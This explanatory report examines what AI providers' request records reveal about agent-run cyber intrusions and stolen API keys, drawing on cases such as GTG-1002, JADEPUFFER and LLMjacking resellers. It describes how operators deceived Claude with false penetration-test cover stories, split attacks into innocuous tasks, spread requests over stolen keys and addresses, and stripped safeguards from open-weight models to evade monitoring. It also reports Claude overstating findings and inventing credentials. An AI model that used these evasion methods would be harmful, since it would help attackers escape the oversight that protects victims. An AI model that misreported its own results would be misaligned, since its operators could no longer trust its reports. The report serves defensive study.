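# Detecting and reporting criminal AI agents from model providers' own records

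## How an AI agent reaches a hosted model

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model's output specifies actions, software called the harness carries them out and returns the results, and the model then produces the next action. Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that a company, the provider, runs the model on servers it owns or rents and sells access over the internet. An agent built on a hosted model must therefore keep sending requests to the provider. For each request, the provider's systems can record the contents, the account, the network address, the time, the volume of text and the model used. These records, called telemetry, may hold evidence of a crime if the agent is breaking into someone's computers. It is less clear how much that evidence reveals, how well a provider can tell criminal use from lawful use, and which duties to monitor customers, verify their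 identities or report them would work.

These questions became practical in late 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used agents running on Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Within a year the method had spread to criminals and lone activists. Most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, used AI to execute or orchestrate the attack. Anthropic picked those cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such intrusions are. In September 2026, Google's investigators described an attacker who built a group of agents from a coding chatbot and written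 instructions, and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

The models come from a few companies. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90 percent of the $37 billion enterprise market at the end of 2025, as cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. A few firms may therefore hold records of a large share of agent-run crime, which is much of the appeal of giving them duties to detect and report it. But several operators in Anthropic's 2026 cases ran their attacks partly or wholly on access stolen from other customers, a practice security firms call LLMjacking.

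### One request, step by step

Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces what happens when a user asks the agent to add a diagram to a project's README file. An agent that breaks into a network goes through the same steps.

The harness first assembles a request containing standing instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. A tool is an operation that the harness can perform for the model. For the shell tool, which runs commands, Codex sends a name, a short description and the parameters that the model can fill in, such as the command and a time limit. It also adds notes on file permissions and the agent's working folder, and puts the user's message last. OpenAI's server adds one system message, and everything else in this first prompt comes from the customer's side. Whoever controls the harness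 therefore writes the agent's instructions and decides what information the model receives about its surroundings.

Each request carries a credential, usually an API key. Anthropic's *Authentication* defines an API key as a static secret that the customer's software sends with every request as a "bearer" token, which means that anyone who presents it gets access. The provider looks up the key to find the account behind it. Anthropic's *API overview* explains that replies from its servers carry a unique request number and the ID of the organisation that the key belongs to. The organisation has limits on its monthly spending and on its requests and tokens per minute. The lookup establishes that the key is valid, but not who sent it. A customer can reduce the risk that someone else is using its credential by giving keys an expiry date, accepting requests only from listed network addresses, or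 replacing keys with short-lived tokens, but Anthropic leaves these choices largely to the customer.

The provider's servers then convert the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for pieces of text, and run the model, which generates new tokens in reply. These form either a final answer or a tool call, which contains a tool's name and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the tool call names the shell tool and gives a command that prints the README file. The command has not run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

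The provider charges the account that holds the API key for input and output tokens, so the bill also indicates how much the account is doing. Tool descriptions count as input, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*. A sample reply in Anthropic's documentation lists 2,095 input tokens and 503 output tokens.

The harness then executes the tool call on a machine that the provider does not control, adds the output to the conversation and sends a new request. The model receives the tool's description and result, but never its code. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the harness was a custom framework that linked Claude to servers for running commands on dedicated penetration-testing machines, operating a web browser and confirming whether an exploit had worked. (Penetration testing is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) Anthropic does run some tools on its own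 servers, including web search and a code-execution sandbox, but the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves.

The loop repeats until the model produces a final message, and one user instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the whole conversation again in each round. If every round adds *k* tokens, the *n*th request contains *nk* tokens, and the first *n* requests together contain *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A session of 100 rounds at 1,000 tokens each produces 100,000 tokens of material, but Codex transmits about five million. An investigator who has a single request from late in a session may therefore have nearly everything that led up to it. But when the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted.

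Resending everything also lets the provider answer each request without storing earlier ones. Bolin gives this as a reason for the design, since some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. The text of an intrusion passes through the provider's servers at every step, but the contract and the provider's policy determine how much of it the provider keeps.

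### Who stands behind a request

The person or group directing the agent is the operator. Operators may do very little. In an example Anthropic gave from the 2025 campaign, the agent spent one to four hours on scanning, analysis and exploitation, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. The agent then spent two to six hours stealing and sorting the contents of a database, a stage that took the human five to twenty minutes.

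The key owner is the customer the provider issued the key to. Telemetry identifies the key owner directly, but the operator can only be inferred. The two are often the same person, or an employee and an employer. They can also differ for lawful reasons. A company may run many programs on one key, and colleagues sometimes share a personal key, although every request is then made under its owner's identity.

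When a key is stolen, the account holder and the person using the key are different people. Customers leave keys in public code, mobile apps and containers (packaged software), and criminals constantly search these places. SecurityBrief, citing Google's research, reports that some password-stealing programs now also collect the configuration files of coding assistants, which may hold keys in plain text. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key or use it to run the attacker's work at someone else's expense, and the activity appears under the owner's name, which hides the attacker.

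Other companies often sit between the customer and the model's developer. For example, a business can rent Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a platform operated by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS may keep prompts and outputs for some models but does not pass them to the developer. It keeps them for up to 30 days for the recent Claude Fable models, and its staff may review them, but it retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. AWS is therefore the provider on Bedrock, in the sense used here, and Anthropic cannot search those conversations for signs of crime. Anthropic itself operates other offerings that customers reach through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, so the model's brand alone does not show who the provider is. A law that placed monitoring duties on "AI developers" would not cover part of the traffic to their models.

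Application companies and gateways form another layer. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes how developers build products on top of large models and pay for access. Thousands of people may use such a product through a single account. A gateway such as OpenRouter forwards requests from many customers to many models and can attach a scrambled identifier for each end user. Without one, according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, all of a customer's users appear as a single user to the company that runs the model, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the rest. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require such identifiers.

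A provider can act more precisely when its customers supply identifiers for their end users. Under the procedure that OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes for GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access. Where the customer supplies identifiers, OpenAI can block the one end user instead. It has used such blocks for suspicious biological and chemical activity, which doesn't show how well they would work against intrusions. The method also relies on intermediaries to identify their users honestly. Fraudulent resellers, which route their customers' traffic through a rotating stock of stolen keys, have no reason to do so. Some of their customers may be ordinary developers looking for a discount, so a request made with a stolen key can come from someone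 who doesn't know it is stolen.

The organisation under attack usually has no contract with the provider and no reason to know that the provider holds evidence about it. Sometimes it also owns the key the attackers are using. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, found AI keys inside the systems they had broken into and used them for their own attack work, which left victims paying for attacks on others as well as losing their data.

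### Measuring errors, and two terms from banking

Any system that searches telemetry for crime will miss some cases and flag some innocent people. Four measures describe how often these errors happen. Suppose a provider has 100 accounts, criminals use 10 of them, and a detector flags 17.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal accounts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Lawful accounts | 9 | 81 | 90 |
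| All accounts | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are criminal, here 10 of 100, or 10 percent. Recall is the share of criminal accounts that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of lawful accounts that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are criminal, here 8 of 17, or about 47 percent. More than half of the flagged accounts are therefore lawful, even though the detector flags only 10 percent of lawful accounts.

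The four measures are linked. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Precision falls as the base rate *b* falls, even if the detector stays the same, and a base rate of 10 percent is generous. A provider can estimate precision by investigating the accounts it flagged. Recall is harder to estimate because the provider can't tell the two criminal accounts in the "not flagged" column from the 81 lawful ones beside them. If a key is stolen, one account may carry both the owner's lawful work and a thief's intrusion on the same afternoon. In that case it makes more sense to count sessions, meaning continuous runs of an agent, than accounts.

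Proposals for duties on providers borrow two terms from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to identify customers, watch transactions and report suspicion. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is, before or during service. A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a bank's confidential report to a state agency about a possibly criminal transaction. AI companies already use the first term loosely. Under the heading "know your customer", OpenAI advises developers to make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or an identity card lowers the risk further. A KYC check identifies the account holder, who is the victim when the key is stolen.

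### Theft, crime and disclosure

A provider that wants to act on its telemetry has three separate tasks: noticing that a key is stolen, recognising that an agent is committing a crime, and deciding whom to tell.

A provider can detect a stolen key by comparing current use with the owner's habits. It may not need to read any prompts, and it can check a suspicion by asking the owner, who normally knows whether the activity is theirs. Recognising a crime depends far more on what the agent is doing and whether anyone gave permission, which the provider's records usually don't show. The operators of the 2025 campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their framework split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A provider can detect key theft but miss crimes, or the reverse, because the two don't always occur together.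 A criminal can carry out an intrusion from an account paid for under a real name, and someone who buys cheap access from a fraudulent reseller may use a stolen key to write a school essay.

Deciding whom to tell raises different problems, because the possible recipients include the key owner, the organisation under attack, the cloud platform and the police, and each can use the information differently. Existing practice often starts with the account holder. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when AWS detects a possible violation on Bedrock, it may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend customers who do not answer. This email could be a victim's first sign that their key was stolen, but if the agent's operator owns the account, it would alert the operator that AWS had noticed the activity.

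## What a provider's records show of an intrusion, and what they miss

Before a provider can decide whom to warn, it has to work out what happened from records that vary in reliability. The text of a conversation is easy to read, but an operator can lie to a model, and the model can be wrong about its own work. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, such as by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Tool results are better evidence because they usually come from the machine under attack, although they pass through a harness that the operator controls. Metadata, such as the time and volume of requests, is hard to fake because it comes from the provider's own systems, but the provider can learn little from it about what the work was for.

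### The stages of an intrusion

The table below follows an agent on a hosted model through an intrusion, assuming the provider has kept the conversation. The extortion stage comes from a ransomware attack in June 2026, and most of the rest comes from the 2025 campaign.

| Stage | Text | Tool calls and results | Metadata | What the provider does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | The target's name or address; a cover story | Scans, web pages, lists of services found | Bursts of requests in parallel sessions | Why the operator chose the target; whether the target agreed |
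| Entry | Requests to find and test a weakness | Attack code and the target's response | Hours of automated work with brief human input | Tests that other software ran and judged |
| Credential theft | Instructions to look for passwords and keys | The passwords and keys themselves | Many similar requests in a row | How the operator got credentials from elsewhere |
| Movement inside the network | Notes on which login opens which system | Login attempts and their outcomes | More requests than a person could type | What the victim's staff noticed or did |
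| Data theft | Instructions on what is valuable; summaries | Database queries and some or all of the data | Far more input than output | Data that the harness copied straight to another server |
| Extortion | The ransom note and a contact address | Commands that encrypt or delete data, and their output | The time of the damage | Negotiations, payment, the fate of the data |

Reconnaissance gives a provider its best chance to warn someone in time. In the 2025 campaign, an operator first gave the framework a target, and the framework then had Claude explore several targets in parallel. Anthropic's servers so received details of technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies before the agents had broken into any of them. In one network that the group later entered, Claude mapped systems across several address ranges and identified the databases.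 It also catalogued hundreds of services on other targets' systems.

At the entry stage, the provider receives the attack code but may not learn whether it worked. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack tool that the cloud-security firm Sysdig observed in June 2026. The tool ran on an internet-exposed model server that Sysdig could monitor. It sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could read the logic of each stage. In one version, the model could only propose attacks, and a separate program decided whether they had succeeded. A provider serving such a tool would have to infer whether an attack had succeeded from the tool's next requests.

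Credential theft leaves the most concrete evidence. In its most frequent stage, run well over a hundred times, Sysdig's attacker gave the model the raw contents of a captured file and asked it to extract every password and key. A provider's record of such a session would contain the victim's working credentials. The provider could tell the victim exactly which ones to change, but anyone who broke into the provider's logs could use them.

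Data theft can show up in the metadata alone. Anthropic noticed that the 2025 agents took in much more data than they wrote, and concluded that they were analysing stolen information instead of explaining things to a human reader. This sign depends on the data passing through the model. If a harness copies a database directly to the operator's server, the provider may receive only the command and a line confirming that it finished. In an intrusion that Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026, an agent extracted the full contents of an internal database in less than two minutes.

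### Identity, permission and events outside the loop

The provider's records contain an account and a network address, but neither necessarily leads to the operator. The address belongs to the machine running the harness, or to a relay in front of it. The victim's records may contain different addresses for the same operation. The attacker in the May intrusion sent 12 requests to a cloud service through 11 addresses in 22 seconds, which defeats any defence that counts requests per address. An investigator who compared the provider's logs with the victim's by address alone could easily find no match.

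It is just as hard to establish whether the operator had permission. The instructions in the tool that Sysdig observed in June described the work at every stage as an authorised penetration test. Clark reads this as a way to keep the model cooperative, which gives operators a reason to write it whether or not it is true. But the targets in this case were practice applications that the operator had set up on a private network. Two days later the tool was working on addresses that match the training labs of HackTheBox, a site where people practise hacking. Clark concludes that the tool might have a legitimate use, though taking computing power from someone else's server is illegal regardless.

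A provider that read all of these requests would find detailed attack work and a claim of permission, but nothing to confirm or refute the claim. The private addresses would be only weak evidence of permission. Companies also use private addresses on their internal networks, so an agent that had already broken into a company would send similar ones.

A provider has no record of the parts of an intrusion that don't involve its models. Anthropic found evidence that the group behind the 2025 campaign handed its access to other teams after the agents had collected intelligence. If those teams worked by hand or used another company's model, Anthropic's records would end at the handover while the intrusion continued.

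### GTG-1002: the provider's view

Anthropic calls the group behind the 2025 campaign GTG-1002. It detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. The operators' cover story worked long enough to get the campaign started, and Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The report gives no start date, so readers can't tell how long the agents had been running before Anthropic detected them.

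Anthropic could reconstruct so much because the agents all ran on Claude. The operators' framework divided each attack among several sub-agents, and software outside the model tracked progress and combined the results. A single session might show only a scan or a password check, but Anthropic could compare sessions and accounts. The agents also wrote structured notes on the services they found, the credentials and data they stole, and the progress of the attack, so that operators could resume work or pass it on. These notes also passed through Anthropic's servers because Claude wrote them.

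The estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work is less well supported than the description of the stages. Anthropic based it on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, sustaining several operations per second. No human could have typed requests at that rate, so the records are strong evidence of automation. But calculating a percentage requires a unit of work, and the report doesn't define one.

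Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort at 10 to 20 percent, but this doesn't closely match the human share of the time, which is somewhere between 1 and 14 percent in the two examples for which the report gives timings. Other stages may have taken people longer, or Anthropic may have measured something other than time.

A larger problem is that Anthropic, as it acknowledges, can see only how people use Claude. Outside Claude, somebody had to build the framework, choose the targets, set up the attack machines and use the access afterwards. The 80 to 90 percent is best read as the AI's share of the work that Anthropic could see, and the AI's share of the whole operation was probably lower.

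Outside security researchers questioned the report when it appeared, partly because it gave them little to check. It contains no network addresses, file fingerprints or other technical indicators that a defender could search for. It names no victims, presents no evidence for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state, and doesn't explain how Anthropic confirmed the handful of successful intrusions. It also recommends that security teams use AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence.

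The account could be true despite these gaps, and a company might reasonably leave out victims' names to protect them. The figure of roughly 30 targets is fairly reliable, because a provider can count targets from the requests it receives. Successful intrusions are harder to confirm from the same records, particularly when some of the successes the model reported were fabricated. The best confirmation would come from the victims, whose systems hold the rest of the evidence.

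### JADEPUFFER: the defender's view

Sysdig had that other half in a later case. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent entered through an internet-facing server running Langflow, an open-source framework for building AI applications. From there it attacked a separate production server, which ran a database and a service that stores configuration settings. The agent sent its code through the Langflow server, where Sysdig captured it. Sysdig also mentions text planted for the attacker to read, which suggests the Langflow server was a decoy.

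Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct payloads, the pieces of code that the agent sent to run on its targets. The clearest evidence of automation was how quickly the agent recovered from a failed login. At 19:34:36 it failed to log in to an administrator account that it had just created on the configuration service. Twelve seconds later it tested two possible causes at once. Nineteen seconds after that, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account and rebuilt it by a different method. The next login worked. The correction took 31 seconds, and Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the code.

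The agent then encrypted all 1,342 of the service's configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Its code generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Sysdig concluded that the victim could not recover the records even by paying.

A provider's records might have changed that conclusion. The agent reacted to the output of its commands throughout the attack, so the displayed key probably went back to the model as a tool result. If the model was hosted and the provider kept the conversation, the provider may have held the only surviving copy of the key. Nobody has reported recovering a key this way, and doing so would have required someone to connect the victim with the right provider before the record expired.

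Sysdig also couldn't tell whether the Bitcoin address in the ransom note came from the agent's instructions. The address is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. It is also a live wallet with 737 confirmed transactions, so the operator could have supplied it. Clark explains that Sysdig has "no visibility into JADEPUFFER's system prompt or agent configuration". The provider could check whether the address first appeared in the instructions or in the model's output.

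The agent also logged in to the production database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal. According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, this suggests that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in. The provider could probably see that the operator supplied the password, but not where the operator got it.

Sources disagree about how much the human contributed. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and pointed the agent at its target. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, thinks the attack was less automated than the headlines suggested and that its operator looked unskilled (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). His reasons include the unsaved keys and the lack of a Bitcoin address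 for the ransom. Sysdig did find an address, though the operator did not necessarily control it. In both accounts, a human directed the agent. Sysdig has strong evidence of how the agent behaved once it was running, but much weaker evidence of what the operator had told it to do.

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the provider behind JADEPUFFER. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of multiple models in the attack, and mentions keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. But Sysdig's own report lists those keys among the secrets the agent searched for on the Langflow server, so they don't reveal which model it was running on. It may have used a hosted model, perhaps through a stolen key, or a model on the operator's own machine.

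A provider could have searched its own records for the agent. Sysdig published the ransom note's email address, the Bitcoin address, an unusual table name and the network addresses used in the attack. If a hosted model wrote the ransom note, the same strings would be in the provider's stored conversations, next to an account number. Searching for these strings is much more precise than searching for intrusions in general, because very few lawful customers would have sent that email address before Sysdig published it. The search would only work if defenders published or shared such details quickly and the provider had kept the text.

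The operator soon attacked the same Langflow server again. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the new attack came after the first report appeared, and that it used the same contact email and one of the same network addresses. This time the agent was delivering a ready-made ransomware program that targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models. When its first attempt to download the program failed, it wrote and revised a series of scripts and found a working method in 5 minutes and 24 seconds.

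A provider would have seen those scripts being written. It would have seen the ransomware's code only if the operator had used the same provider to write it. Once the ransomware starts encrypting, it runs without a model. The operator returned, so any measures taken against them after the first attack were not enough. A provider may have closed the operator's account and the operator then opened another, or no provider may ever have noticed.

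### How visibility depends on the route

Both cases involved an agent, but it is clear only in the first which model the agent used and how it got access to that model. The access route determines who can have a record of the conversation. The table compares five routes, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing their use.

| Route to the model | Who can hold prompts and tool results | Whom the account identifies | Main weakness for an investigator |
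|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The provider | The key owner | Stolen keys; contracts that prevent storage |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company, and the customer if it logs its own use | The cloud customer | The model's developer may have no access |
| Reseller or gateway | The intermediary and the provider | The intermediary, or the owner of a stolen key | One account may cover many users, and one user may appear under many accounts |
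| Exposed self-hosted server | The server's owner | Usually nobody | The owner is rarely watching |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own machine | The operator | Nobody | No independent record of the prompts |

Direct access gives the fullest record because the provider can connect the text, the tool results and the account's history, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. A zero data retention contract removes most of the text, but not necessarily the metadata.

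Who can read prompts sent through a cloud platform depends on the platform, the model and the contract. AWS, for example, keeps prompts sent through Bedrock for some Claude models but not for others, and passes none of them to Anthropic. An investigator looking into an intrusion run through Bedrock would therefore need to ask AWS for the prompts rather than Anthropic, and for some models AWS would not have them either.

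A customer whose access keys are stolen sometimes has better records than the provider. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security firm Permiso, describes attackers who used exposed keys to run a sexual role-playing service on other companies' Bedrock accounts. Permiso captured the full prompts and responses, which quickly revealed what the attackers were doing. If the customer has turned on logging, it can hold a complete record of what the attackers did, which matters most when the cloud company keeps nothing.

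A legitimate gateway can help an investigator separate one user from the rest, since it handles every prompt and may be able to link each one to a customer. A criminal reseller that rotates stolen keys makes this harder, because a single intrusion may appear in the provider's records as short fragments under the names of many unrelated victims of key theft.

Operators also look for gateways that companies have left open by mistake. The newsletter article *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* relays findings by GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet scanning. From 28 December 2025, two network addresses probed more than 73 model endpoints for misconfigured proxy servers that might give access to commercial models. They generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days. Anyone who found such a proxy could send requests to the provider under the name of the company that ran it.

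A self-hosted server has no provider in the sense used here. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, requires no password by default, and researchers have counted roughly 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet in more than 130 countries. Anyone who finds one can use it without an account, a quota or a bill. Clark points out that it is difficult to rely on the owner's logs because an owner who leaves a server open is usually not monitoring it and is likely to notice only heavier use of the hardware.

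The attack tool from June 2026 therefore makes this route look more visible than it normally is. Sysdig could read each instruction because the tool happened to choose a server that Sysdig was monitoring. On most of the other exposed servers, nobody would have read the same instructions, and a law that placed duties on commercial providers would not have covered them.

When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, no model provider has a record of the intrusion. A company that rents out the hardware may know who paid for it and how much they used it, but it doesn't normally receive the prompts. Investigators then have to work from the victim's machines, as Sysdig did with JADEPUFFER.

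### Splitting an operation over several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work, citing a Chinese influence operation as an example. Intrusion tools can also use different models. The one that Sysdig observed in June requested at least seven by name, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an Ollama server can't supply. Clark infers that the tool was built to work with any model and that its operator had redirected it to a free server. If so, switching providers would take little more than a change of settings.

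When an intrusion is split among models from different providers, how much each provider can see depends on which model holds the plan. Suppose one model directs the intrusion and others carry out small tasks. The directing model needs the results of earlier steps to choose the next one, so its provider receives at least a summary of the whole operation. The other providers receive only isolated requests that could come from an ordinary administrator, such as identifying the software on a server or sorting a file of customer records.

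Ordinary software can also contain the plan for an attack. The framework behind GTG-1002 tracked the state of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next, and the June tool gave the model a narrow role at each stage. If an operator sent those stages to different companies, there might be no provider that received the overall plan. Anthropic could piece together GTG-1002 because all the pieces were in its own records. If three companies had each served a third of the work, each could have found a suspicious fragment, but none could have counted 30 targets with the same confidence.

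The loss affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Stolen passwords and a ransom note are incriminating, or at least alarming, even in isolation. A sequence, such as a scan followed by a break-in and then by unusually large inputs, is harder to detect when each provider has only part of it. Metadata also becomes less informative, because an operation that makes several requests per second looks slower to each provider when it is spread over three. Providers could recover some of this evidence by sharing what they find, but they would first have to recognise that their fragments came from the same operation.

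### Do criminals simply move to open-weight models?

Criminals can avoid a provider's monitoring by downloading an open-weight model, removing its safeguards and running it in private. The tool that Sysdig observed in June requested a version of Meta's Llama with the safeguards already removed. A common objection to monitoring is therefore that it only pushes criminals towards open-weight models. Whether many will switch depends on what they lose by leaving the hosted models.

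Operators who use open-weight models instead of hosted ones lose some capability. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months, and the largest need expensive hardware. Three of the four open-weight models that the June tool requested were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). An operator who needs the strongest available model, perhaps to find an unknown weakness in a well-defended network, has good reason to stay with a hosted one.

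But many intrusions don't need the strongest model. Clark notes that none of JADEPUFFER's individual techniques was new or sophisticated, and the agent relied on weaknesses that had been public for years. And if open-weight models are only months behind, those available in late 2026 have probably caught up with the hosted model that GTG-1002 used in September 2025. The gap may let providers monitor attacks that need the newest abilities, but only until open-weight models can carry out the same attacks.

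Operators' behaviour so far only partly supports the objection. GTG-1002 was well resourced and could presumably have run its own model, yet its operators took the trouble to deceive Claude. Several operators in Anthropic's 2026 cases used stolen access to hosted models. ZeroFox, a security firm, saw rapid growth in both the trade in stolen AI credentials and chatbots adapted for crime during the first half of 2026. People would have little reason to buy stolen credentials if free models served them equally well.

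The operator on the exposed server used an unmonitored route, but perhaps not to avoid monitoring. Clark attributes the choice mainly to cost, since the tool made hundreds of model calls per attack and the server was free to use. Stolen keys to hosted models are attractive for the same reason. Neither case shows what operators do after a provider detects and bans them. The best test of displacement would be to follow banned operators and see whether they give up, open new accounts, steal other keys or change models, but no provider has published such figures.

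The available cases also come from organizations that see only some intrusions. Anthropic reports on Claude, and Sysdig reports on the machines it monitors. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately appears in neither company's reports unless the victim's logs show signs of an agent, and even then the model usually remains unknown. JADEPUFFER could have been such a case. The known cases therefore probably understate the use of open-weight models, though nobody can calculate by how much.

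Even so, the word "only" in the objection is too strong. Monitoring can help the victims of an operation already under way, as when Anthropic notified organisations attacked by GTG-1002, and this benefit remains if the operators later move elsewhere. Forcing an operator onto a weaker model or an unreliable borrowed server may also slow the next attack. But the more careful operators are likely to move first, which would leave providers watching a growing share of novices and lawful customers.

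Switching models also takes some skill, at least for now, because the operator has to adapt the harness and check that the new model can still do the work. ZeroFox had not yet seen anyone selling a packaged toolkit for agent-run attacks, and it judged the code that autonomous agents write to be unreliable. If criminals start to sell a harness and a capable open-weight model as one product, switching will become much easier, and providers' records will cover less of the problem.

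## Telling a thief from the owner of a stolen key

Key theft should be easier to establish than a crime, because the owner can confirm it. Even so, thieves in several documented cases used stolen keys for weeks before anyone stopped them.

### From leak to resale

Thieves search for exposed keys on a large scale. Anthropic describes a French-speaking affiliate of ShinyHunters, known as frkoo, who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned their code for secrets. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* (2026) reports that security researchers found 2,863 working Google keys in public web code. Google originally used these keys to identify a project for billing. Once someone enabled Gemini in the same project, the keys also gave access to Gemini models, and the owner received no further warning.

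Password-stealing malware is another source of stolen keys. In August 2026, a dealer on Telegram gave away data from 5,871 infected computers. Okta, a company that sells login software, examined the data and found 24 working keys for AI services and thousands of session tokens, the strings that keep a browser logged in. Of 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 had not expired. A thief can use an unexpired token to enter the account without a password or a second login check.

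Other thefts begin when someone breaks into a company's cloud account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled during 2026. The attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). In several incidents, they switched on AI services that the victim had never used (Sugue, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, 2026), which can leave a company with a large bill for those services.

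Before selling or using a key, thieves check that it works. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a group that sent requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes attackers whose first calls only listed the services and permissions a stolen credential gave them. These tests may be the earliest trace of a theft in a provider's records, but they barely affect the owner's bill.

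The trade in stolen access has grown quickly. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, dates the practice to May 2024 and finds an organised market by early 2026. Google calls the resellers' gateways "LLM Mixers", and the security firm Unit 42 calls them transfer stations. In some cases Unit 42 has handled, attackers added an exposed credential to a gateway within minutes.

One such service, Jet Night, sells unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. A thief who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is roughly $2 per call, which suggests agents resending long conversations more than people asking short questions. It would take a month's fees from more than 16,000 customers to cover that bill, and Google's researchers believe the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

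Criminals can also feed stolen keys directly to an attack tool. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security firm Bitsight on 16 criminal forums. One seller on these forums offers a tool called MONST3R-AI. The buyer pastes in stolen keys, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 scanned systems, but Bitsight could not verify this. A thief who uses the budget setting to limit spending on each key is less likely to run up a bill that alarms the owner.

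Some sellers of cheap access steal from their own customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50021 advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it had customers install stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, the malware stayed on the customer's computer and sent the thieves each new login after the old one stopped working. Cancelling a key gives little protection while the owner's computer remains infected.

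### How long thefts last, and who notices

GTG-50029 is Anthropic's name for a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The campaign lasted a month and ran entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist collected them from public containers and spread requests across the keys so that the activity blended in with each owner's traffic. They targeted 42 organisations, broke into at least 14 and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members. Anthropic says it identified and disrupted the campaign, and does not mention any key owner who noticed it first.

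The ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic groups together as GTG-50014, took one company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one of them for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. The key had leaked through a supplier, so the owner might have searched its own systems and found no break-in. Anthropic again reports that it detected the activity itself and mentions no earlier alarm from an owner. Another group, GTG-50020, switched its attacks to a victim's keys as soon as it had them.

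An owner who spots a theft can cancel the key within minutes, and the theft may never appear in a provider's report. These cases therefore don't show that owners never notice.

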